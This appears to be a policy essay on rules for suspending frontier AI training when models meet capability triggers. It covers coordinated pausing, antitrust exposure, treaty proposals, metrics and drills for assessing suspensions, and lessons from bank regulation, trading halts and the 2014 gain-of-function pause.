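A large enough penalty deters violations even without trust, which is the main advantage of a law over a promise. Penalties work best inside one country, because American officials can't fine a Chinese laboratory that has no business in the United States. Between countries, governments have to rely more on verification, which discourages cheating only if the honest side can resume training in response. This is a problem for a mandatory suspension, which takes the restart decision away from the developer. If a law allows a restart because of a foreign rival,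 the national government should make that decision openly, under a procedure set in advance.

The game also leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk if both sides continue training. A foreign rival's progress doesn't make the suspended model any safer.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to stop several developers together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

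1. Developers, or outside assessors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

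The third step is the important addition because it keeps rivals from overtaking the developer that reported the danger, so developers lose less by reporting honestly. It also covers models that may be about to develop the same ability. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why the others stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each can quietly continue |
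| Agreement among developers | They have promised one another | Antitrust law; members can leave |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Antitrust law; dependence on a single auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law requires testing and pausing | It needs a legislature and a capable regulator |

The fourth version is a mandatory suspension that can extend beyond the model that failed, which makes false alarms far more disruptive. The earlier estimate was 52 false threshold notices a year among five developers, each causing an eight-day stop. If every notice stopped all five, the stops would add up to 416 days a year, leaving no time for training. A workable rule would stop the first developer at once and the others only after an outside retest confirmed the result. If the retest had a 5% chance of repeating the mistake, the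 industry would face two or three mistaken general stops a year, which is still a lot.

The rule should also define "related work" narrowly. If Tern reached the trigger through a particular kind of RL on hacking tasks, rivals could pause that kind of training and test their own checkpoints. A company whose models were far below the trigger could then continue training.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

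The middle two versions could be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

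The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But that statement asked governments to support a global effort, and the plaintiffs don't object to companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to a company slowing down on its own.

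The suit looks weak on the facts so far. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts have long held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. Four executives can publicly favour an idea without having agreed to do anything about it.

If the companies did make an agreement, however, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the antitrust laws don't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Companies can probably agree on how to test a model without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay better products would be much more open to challenge.

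Amodei foresaw the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate or at least enable talks between laboratories, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude. Even if the government granted Amodei's waiver for safety conversations, it would not clearly allow laboratories to agree to stop training together.

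Anthropic has also made a milder request, for guidance from regulators on which kinds of safety coordination current antitrust law allows. Even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case can discourage companies from working together. Guidance would reassure companies that the government won't sue them, but private plaintiffs, who brought the September suit, still could.

A law that requires the stop avoids most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. This is a fairly strong argument for a mandatory rule over a private pact. The regulator, rather than the company, should also warn other developers which type of ability to test for, without revealing how the first model was trained.

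### Two designs for an international stop

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They have drafted a full treaty, which Lifland names as one of two deals the United States might seek. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) offers a much shorter proposal.

| | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI |
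|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^24 operations, or further training of older models above 10^23; pause orders for worrying abilities below those limits | Any general model with over 10^12 parameters, over 10^25 training operations, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, unless its safety can be guaranteed |
| Verification | Registered chips in declared buildings, inspectors on site, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | An international agency, chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
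| If a state refuses | No chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | No response specified; every UN member is supposed to sign |

The treaty draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to move to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities, a technical body could order a pause at its discretion.

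The draft's central weakness is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres or a pause of their own companies' training runs. They would be the governing council's only members at first, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. A surprise inspection would also need both to agree. Each country would keep its own intelligence services, and a veto would look suspicious, but inspections are supposed to resolve such suspicions.

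Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by ability, but they argue that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing checkpoints partly addresses this problem, because it measures abilities as they appear. They respond, persuasively, that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. The drawback of their caution is that the treaty would halt nearly all frontier training, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. It would also ban much AI research, because better methods reduce the computing needed for training every year.

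PauseAI's limits would also cover every current frontier model, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. PauseAI urges individual countries to act immediately, while accepting that none can be expected to give up its competitive position for long, and it doesn't explain what should happen if a major power stays out. Scher and colleagues do, but their answer may be the most dangerous part of their plan. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike on a data centre, but a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have made that promise. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or hold back every other country, which is plausible but makes the plan depend almost entirely on those two.

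Two rival countries might find a narrower agreement easier to reach. Each could suspend training by its own developers at a shared capability threshold, using tests that both countries had helped to write, and let the other check that the training had stopped. This wouldn't restrict most training or prevent secret projects, so it would suit governments that were more worried about the same kind of accident than about each other.

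### What anyone has promised so far

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

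The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. As described, it sets no capability threshold and requires no one to stop training. Monitoring during training would at least produce the results needed to trigger a suspension. The regular meetings may raise the antitrust question again, because the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal government approval doesn't protect competitors who make an illegal agreement.

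Talks with China have produced even fewer binding rules for developers. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei welcomed it as a hotline for reporting incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. Whether or not Xi's call was sincere, it weakens the claim that China would refuse even to discuss limits.

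The most specific result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's account that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. None of these announcements mentions stopping a training run. The safety channel could still be useful if each government used it to tell the other when a model had met a trigger and what kind of ability was involved. This would take little effort and give both governments some practice at trusting each other's reports before they had to rely on them.

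## Judging whether the rule works

A suspension rule might not make the public safer even if every developer obeyed it. The trigger might be so high that no model ever met it, or so low that regulators spent their time on false alarms. An assessor needs records from each test and suspension to tell whether either has happened. Few models will meet a trigger in any one year, so the assessor will also have to learn from drills and from older rules that stop other activities.

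### What an assessor should record

| Measure | How to work it out | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed crossings | Retest stored checkpoints that passed at the time | The new test may share the old one's faults |
| False alarms | Share of suspensions that an independent retest contradicts | The retest can be wrong too |
| Time from result to stop | From the score that meets the trigger to the last change in the model's weights | A late test delays the start of the clock |
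| Time to notification | From the same score to the first notice | A fast notice may contain little |
| Work that continued elsewhere | Chip-hours spent on copies, related runs and unexplained jobs | False labels |
| Time to restart | Days from stop to approval, split between company and regulator | A hasty, incomplete response makes the company look quick |
| Overrides attempted | Orders and requests to continue, including failed ones | Pressure in conversation leaves no record |
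| Safety work completed | Safeguards that outsiders attacked and failed to break | Counting hours or documents instead |

Tern's developer halted RL 30 minutes after the score met the trigger and notified the regulator after 2 hours 25 minutes. The company then took 20 days to respond, and the regulator took another 20 days to approve a restart. The chief executive in the earlier example tried at least three ways to get around the stop.

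Missed crossings matter most and are the hardest to count. In the earlier calculation, 10 of the 865 checkpoints that passed had really crossed the threshold. An assessor who retested 50 of the 865 at random with a perfect test would have only a 45% chance of finding any of the 10, and would need about 220 retests to raise that chance to 95%. It makes more sense to start with checkpoints that scored just below the trigger. When a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the assessor should also work backwards through its earlier checkpoints to find when the ability appeared. US bank law similarly requires an inspector general to review how officials supervised any bank whose failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund.

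To detect work that continued elsewhere, Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every computing job and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divided their computing power. Each disclosure would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company doesn't count as capabilities research. With extra auditing, they think the error in these reported figures could be as low as about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. Even with an error that small, Tern's developer could hide 6,000 of its 100,000 chips, enough to continue the RL run at 30% of its old speed.

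The regulator should publish missed crossings and false alarms together. An agency judged only on false alarms can improve its record by raising the trigger, and nobody would notice the extra misses for some time.

### Rehearsing a suspension

Lifland and colleagues argued in August that the US government could already make companies slow down with little setup time, but that preparation would make doing so cheaper and more effective. Drills are an inexpensive way to prepare. In the first, company and regulator staff could spend an afternoon talking through an invented test result, using the real forms and telephone numbers. They will probably find that a number is out of date, or that two people each thought the other would file the notice.

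Later drills should come without warning. The regulator could plant a false score in the test software and measure how long the company takes to halt a real run, cut off staff access and send the first notice. The company would also learn whether any of its security tools depend on the model it has just switched off. Engineers would then resume training from the saved checkpoint. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, stopping 20,000 chips for six hours would cost $360,000.

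Inspectors need practice as well. A few trusted engineers could run falsely labelled jobs while the inspectors try to find them. If the inspectors found 14 of 20, their detection rate would be about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. To deter a breach worth $1 billion, a fine would have to exceed about $1.1 billion if the true rate were 88% and $2.2 billion if it were 46%, even if every detected breach led to a penalty.

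Reviewers could also practise on an invented restart request with a deliberate flaw. American nuclear plants must exercise their emergency plans at least every two years, but AI companies change their staff and systems so fast that a drill every six months seems more suitable. The main danger is that someone will mistake a real alarm for a drill, so staff should complete the halt before anyone tells them whether it was real.

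### Bank capital, a trigger that came too late

American regulators have used an automatic trigger for banks since the early 1990s. The banking crisis of the 1980s had cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Supervisors had often known about the problems but hesitated. In 1991 GAO examined 72 cases and found that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of them.

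Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank whose capital drops below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, must limit its growth and submit a plan to recover. If a stricter measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must normally close the bank within 90 days.

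The rule didn't prevent the next wave of losses. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO*, a news report on those findings, explains that problems with a bank's assets, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, and that by then the bank "may not be able to recover regardless of the regulatory action imposed". GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in 1991, the same year Congress based the system on it.

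In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider other triggers, such as the quality of a bank's assets, though it warned that this one might be difficult to put into practice. Regulators considered the idea but never adopted it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, and both had held enough capital to avoid the automatic restrictions. Discretion did no better, as Signature's regulator didn't substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed. GAO also found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for stepping up enforcement often lacked measurable criteria for examiners to use (Reg Report, 2024).

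The Federal Reserve's head of banking supervision defended the system in a 2011 letter quoted in American Banker. He accepted that the capital triggers react late and don't prevent losses, but thought they made regulators treat failing banks consistently and close them promptly. That is a real benefit, though much smaller than the one Congress wanted.

An automatic rule can make officials act promptly, but only on the danger it measures, which is another reason to keep an incident trigger for AI. The comparison with banks is otherwise fairly loose. Thousands of banks report figures under common accounting rules, and enough of them fail for auditors to find patterns. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody wants to wait for several catastrophes before judging the trigger. An AI test may also give an earlier warning than bank capital does, because a model usually has a dangerous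 ability before anyone misuses it.

### Trading halts and the rush to get out

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The United States adopted these circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The index hit the first limit on four days in March 2020 but never the second. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

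China's stock-market circuit breaker lasted four days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators abandoned the rule that evening.

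One explanation is that traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical paper in 1994. The evidence is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit triggers a short auction. China's two limits were also unusually close together, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

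AI developers might also hurry as they near a trigger. If Tern had scored 5 against its trigger of 6, the company could have rushed to give staff the model or finish a useful experiment before the next test. An assessor can check whether computing use and internal access rise as scores approach a trigger. The small gap in China's rule also suggests that a restarted run could soon stop again if its new trigger is too close to its current score. Tern resumes with a score of 7 and a new trigger of 14. If the regulator had chosen 8, the run would probably have stopped again within three days.

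The success of trading halts in the stock market is limited evidence about a two-month suspension of AI training. A trading halt interrupts many frightened sellers, and pressure to sell can build up while it lasts, whereas one company controls a training run and the model doesn't change while the run is stopped. A 15-minute trading halt also costs very little.

### The pause in virus research

In the summer of 2014, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were possibly exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. After these accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding on 17 October for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily.

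The pause first affected 18 or 21 projects, depending on the account. Officials later let about half of them continue, either because the work didn't fit the definition or because they thought public health needed it. Some of those decisions were probably right, since MERS was spreading and researchers needed animals to test treatments on. Still, if half the stopped work resumes under exemptions, an assessor should ask whether the original definition was too broad or the exemptions too generous.

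In one case the National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced the pause with a trigger. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, continue experiments on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and tell NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that mice infected with one altered virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. (NIH added that the viruses in question were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.) Years after the experiment, the two sides were still arguing about what counted as a report, which is a strong reason for an AI rule to count its deadlines from a time that software records.

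NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began, and a new committee began reviewing the riskiest proposals before they received funding. By 2021 it had reviewed only three projects. In 2023 federal auditors found that the department running the reviews had not explained clearly enough which research they covered. President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, so the first pause evidently hadn't settled how to handle this research.

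Nobody can say whether the pause prevented an accident, because pandemics that start in laboratories are too rare for three years without one to prove anything. The same will be true of AI suspensions. The US government also had a simpler task with virus research, since it could stop much of it by withholding funding, whereas frontier AI developers pay for their own training. Officials could also consider virus projects one at a time, while an AI company's training runs share data, code and earlier models.

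### How far SB 27 might slow progress

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project think SB 27's cap and waiting period might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They can't be much more exact while the cap's percentage and the length of the wait are still blank. They also worry that the exemption for smaller models could make both measures much less effective.

The effect of a cap could depend heavily on the percentage. Larsen and Dean estimate a year's delay if capabilities research is capped at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. In their example, this research takes 64% before the cap, so a 15% cap would cut it by 77%, while a 60% cap would cut it by only 6%. Lifland estimates that a waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, assuming a wait of 60 to 90 days that also begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement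 in a model. Lifland calls that last assumption generous.

SB 27's cap wouldn't start until April 2027. One member of the AI Futures Project puts the median date for fully automated AI research in May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If the earliest of these forecasts is right, the cap would be in force for about a month before then. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would prefer to combine a cap with a deployment lag, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag does more in the long term. They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better than lags, but add that they may well change their minds.

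The forecasts without any new rule are at least as uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by changing how quickly AI learns to judge whether a good test result will be useful in practice. If that judgement improves at the original model's rate, AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything in June 2027; at a sixth of that rate, this happens in February 2029. The 20-month difference from this one assumption is larger than the optimistic estimate of SB 27's entire effect.

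These are all modelled effects. Nobody has observed a legal cap or a compulsory wait slowing an AI company, because neither has existed yet. OpenAI resumed its largest RL run three weeks after announcing its finding on Astra, and Anthropic put off a pretraining run for at least six weeks. We don't know how much later any ability arrived as a result, because nobody knows when it would have arrived otherwise.

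Better records wouldn't fully solve this. At the pace METR most recently estimated, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of 12. An assessor therefore couldn't detect a 60-day delay by measuring one model's time horizon. Combining results from many models over a year or two might reveal a delay as long as supporters of SB 27 hope for, if nothing else changed the pace during that period.

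### What delay costs

Suspending one model's training is fairly cheap. If Tern's 20,000 chips had no other use, leaving them idle for 41 days and running them at quarter speed for nine more would cost about $69 million. Customers could keep using older models, and most of the company's research would continue.

Slowing the whole industry could do far more harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about a million more deaths. A catastrophe that wiped out a tenth of humanity would kill about 820 million people. On those figures, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points (1 million ÷ 820 million).

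The one-tenth is invented, and the calculation leaves out every other benefit of AI and the possibility that a delay would increase the danger by letting a careless rival take the lead. But it does show what each side has to believe. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that an extra year would do nothing to reduce it, should oppose the delay. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of safety research would remove even a twentieth of it, should probably accept the delay.

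Some of the benefit may be available without delaying new abilities. In Gan's model, if full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, diverting computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance to 14%. Whether to slow capabilities research as well depends largely on how much better off customers would be once the most advanced AI was finished, and Amodei is very hopeful about that.

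A suspension could also shrink the US lead over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the US little or not at all overall, because the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A 60-day suspension would barely reduce that advantage. The advantage would be worth less in a long suspension if export controls failed, an objection Parrack also considers.

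### Progress after a stop

A suspension could also be followed by a jump in capabilities, because chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods during the stop, and the developer can use both at once when it ends. AI Impacts calls this potential an overhang, which it defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. Limits on computing power might enlarge the overhang by pushing researchers to look for efficient methods that they could later use on a much larger scale.

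The amount of hardware that builds up during a suspension depends heavily on its length. In ronbodkin's model, computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a developer would have about 18% more after 60 days and nearly three times as much after a year, so a short suspension lets little extra hardware build up. Progress in methods is a bigger concern, because a rule that stops only one model lets research on others continue at almost full speed.

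An assessor could measure how much lost progress a model makes up after a suspension by comparing its scores with a projection of their earlier trend. If Tern's training stopped for 41 days and its scores were 25 days behind the projection three months later, it would have made up 16 days. Because the projection is an estimate, this figure would be rough for one model and more useful as an average over several.

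felipecalerof warns that pausing and resuming before the critical period could leave people with the same amount of time during it, or less. That is a serious criticism of a general pause that begins too early and ends suddenly. It has less force against suspending a single model, because the main purpose there is to have safeguards ready before the model gets any stronger. If Tern caught up completely but restarted behind safeguards that outsiders had tried and failed to break, the suspension would still have been worthwhile.

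### The Astra pause and the June order

The same measures can be applied to the two most relevant events so far, OpenAI's pause on some Astra work and the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Measure | Astra, from August 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed crossings | Unknown; an earlier checkpoint may already have crossed | Not measurable; the government published no threshold |
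| False alarms | Probably not one; OpenAI confirmed its finding, and the AI Security Institute's later tests supported it | Disputed; Anthropic called the weaknesses minor |
| Time from result to stop | Unknown; OpenAI hasn't published when the test met its standard | Unknown; officials haven't disclosed when they learned of the weaknesses |
| Time to notification | One day from finding to public announcement; any earlier notice to officials is unknown | Unknown |
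| Work that continued elsewhere | Some Astra training and smaller runs; the amount of computing is unknown | Training apparently continued; the order covered access |
| Time to restart | 21 days from the announcement to the restart of the large RL run | Unknown; no clear public date for the end of the restriction |
| Overrides attempted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety work completed | New monitoring and isolation; how well they resist attack is largely unknown | Unknown |

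OpenAI does better here than the government, mainly because it published dates and some test results. Even so, an outsider can't tell how much work stopped or whether anyone tried to prevent the stoppage. Most of the missing entries are times, dates and counts that the company or the officials already have. Publishing them wouldn't help anyone build or misuse a model, so a suspension law could require the regulator to release them within 30 days of each restart.
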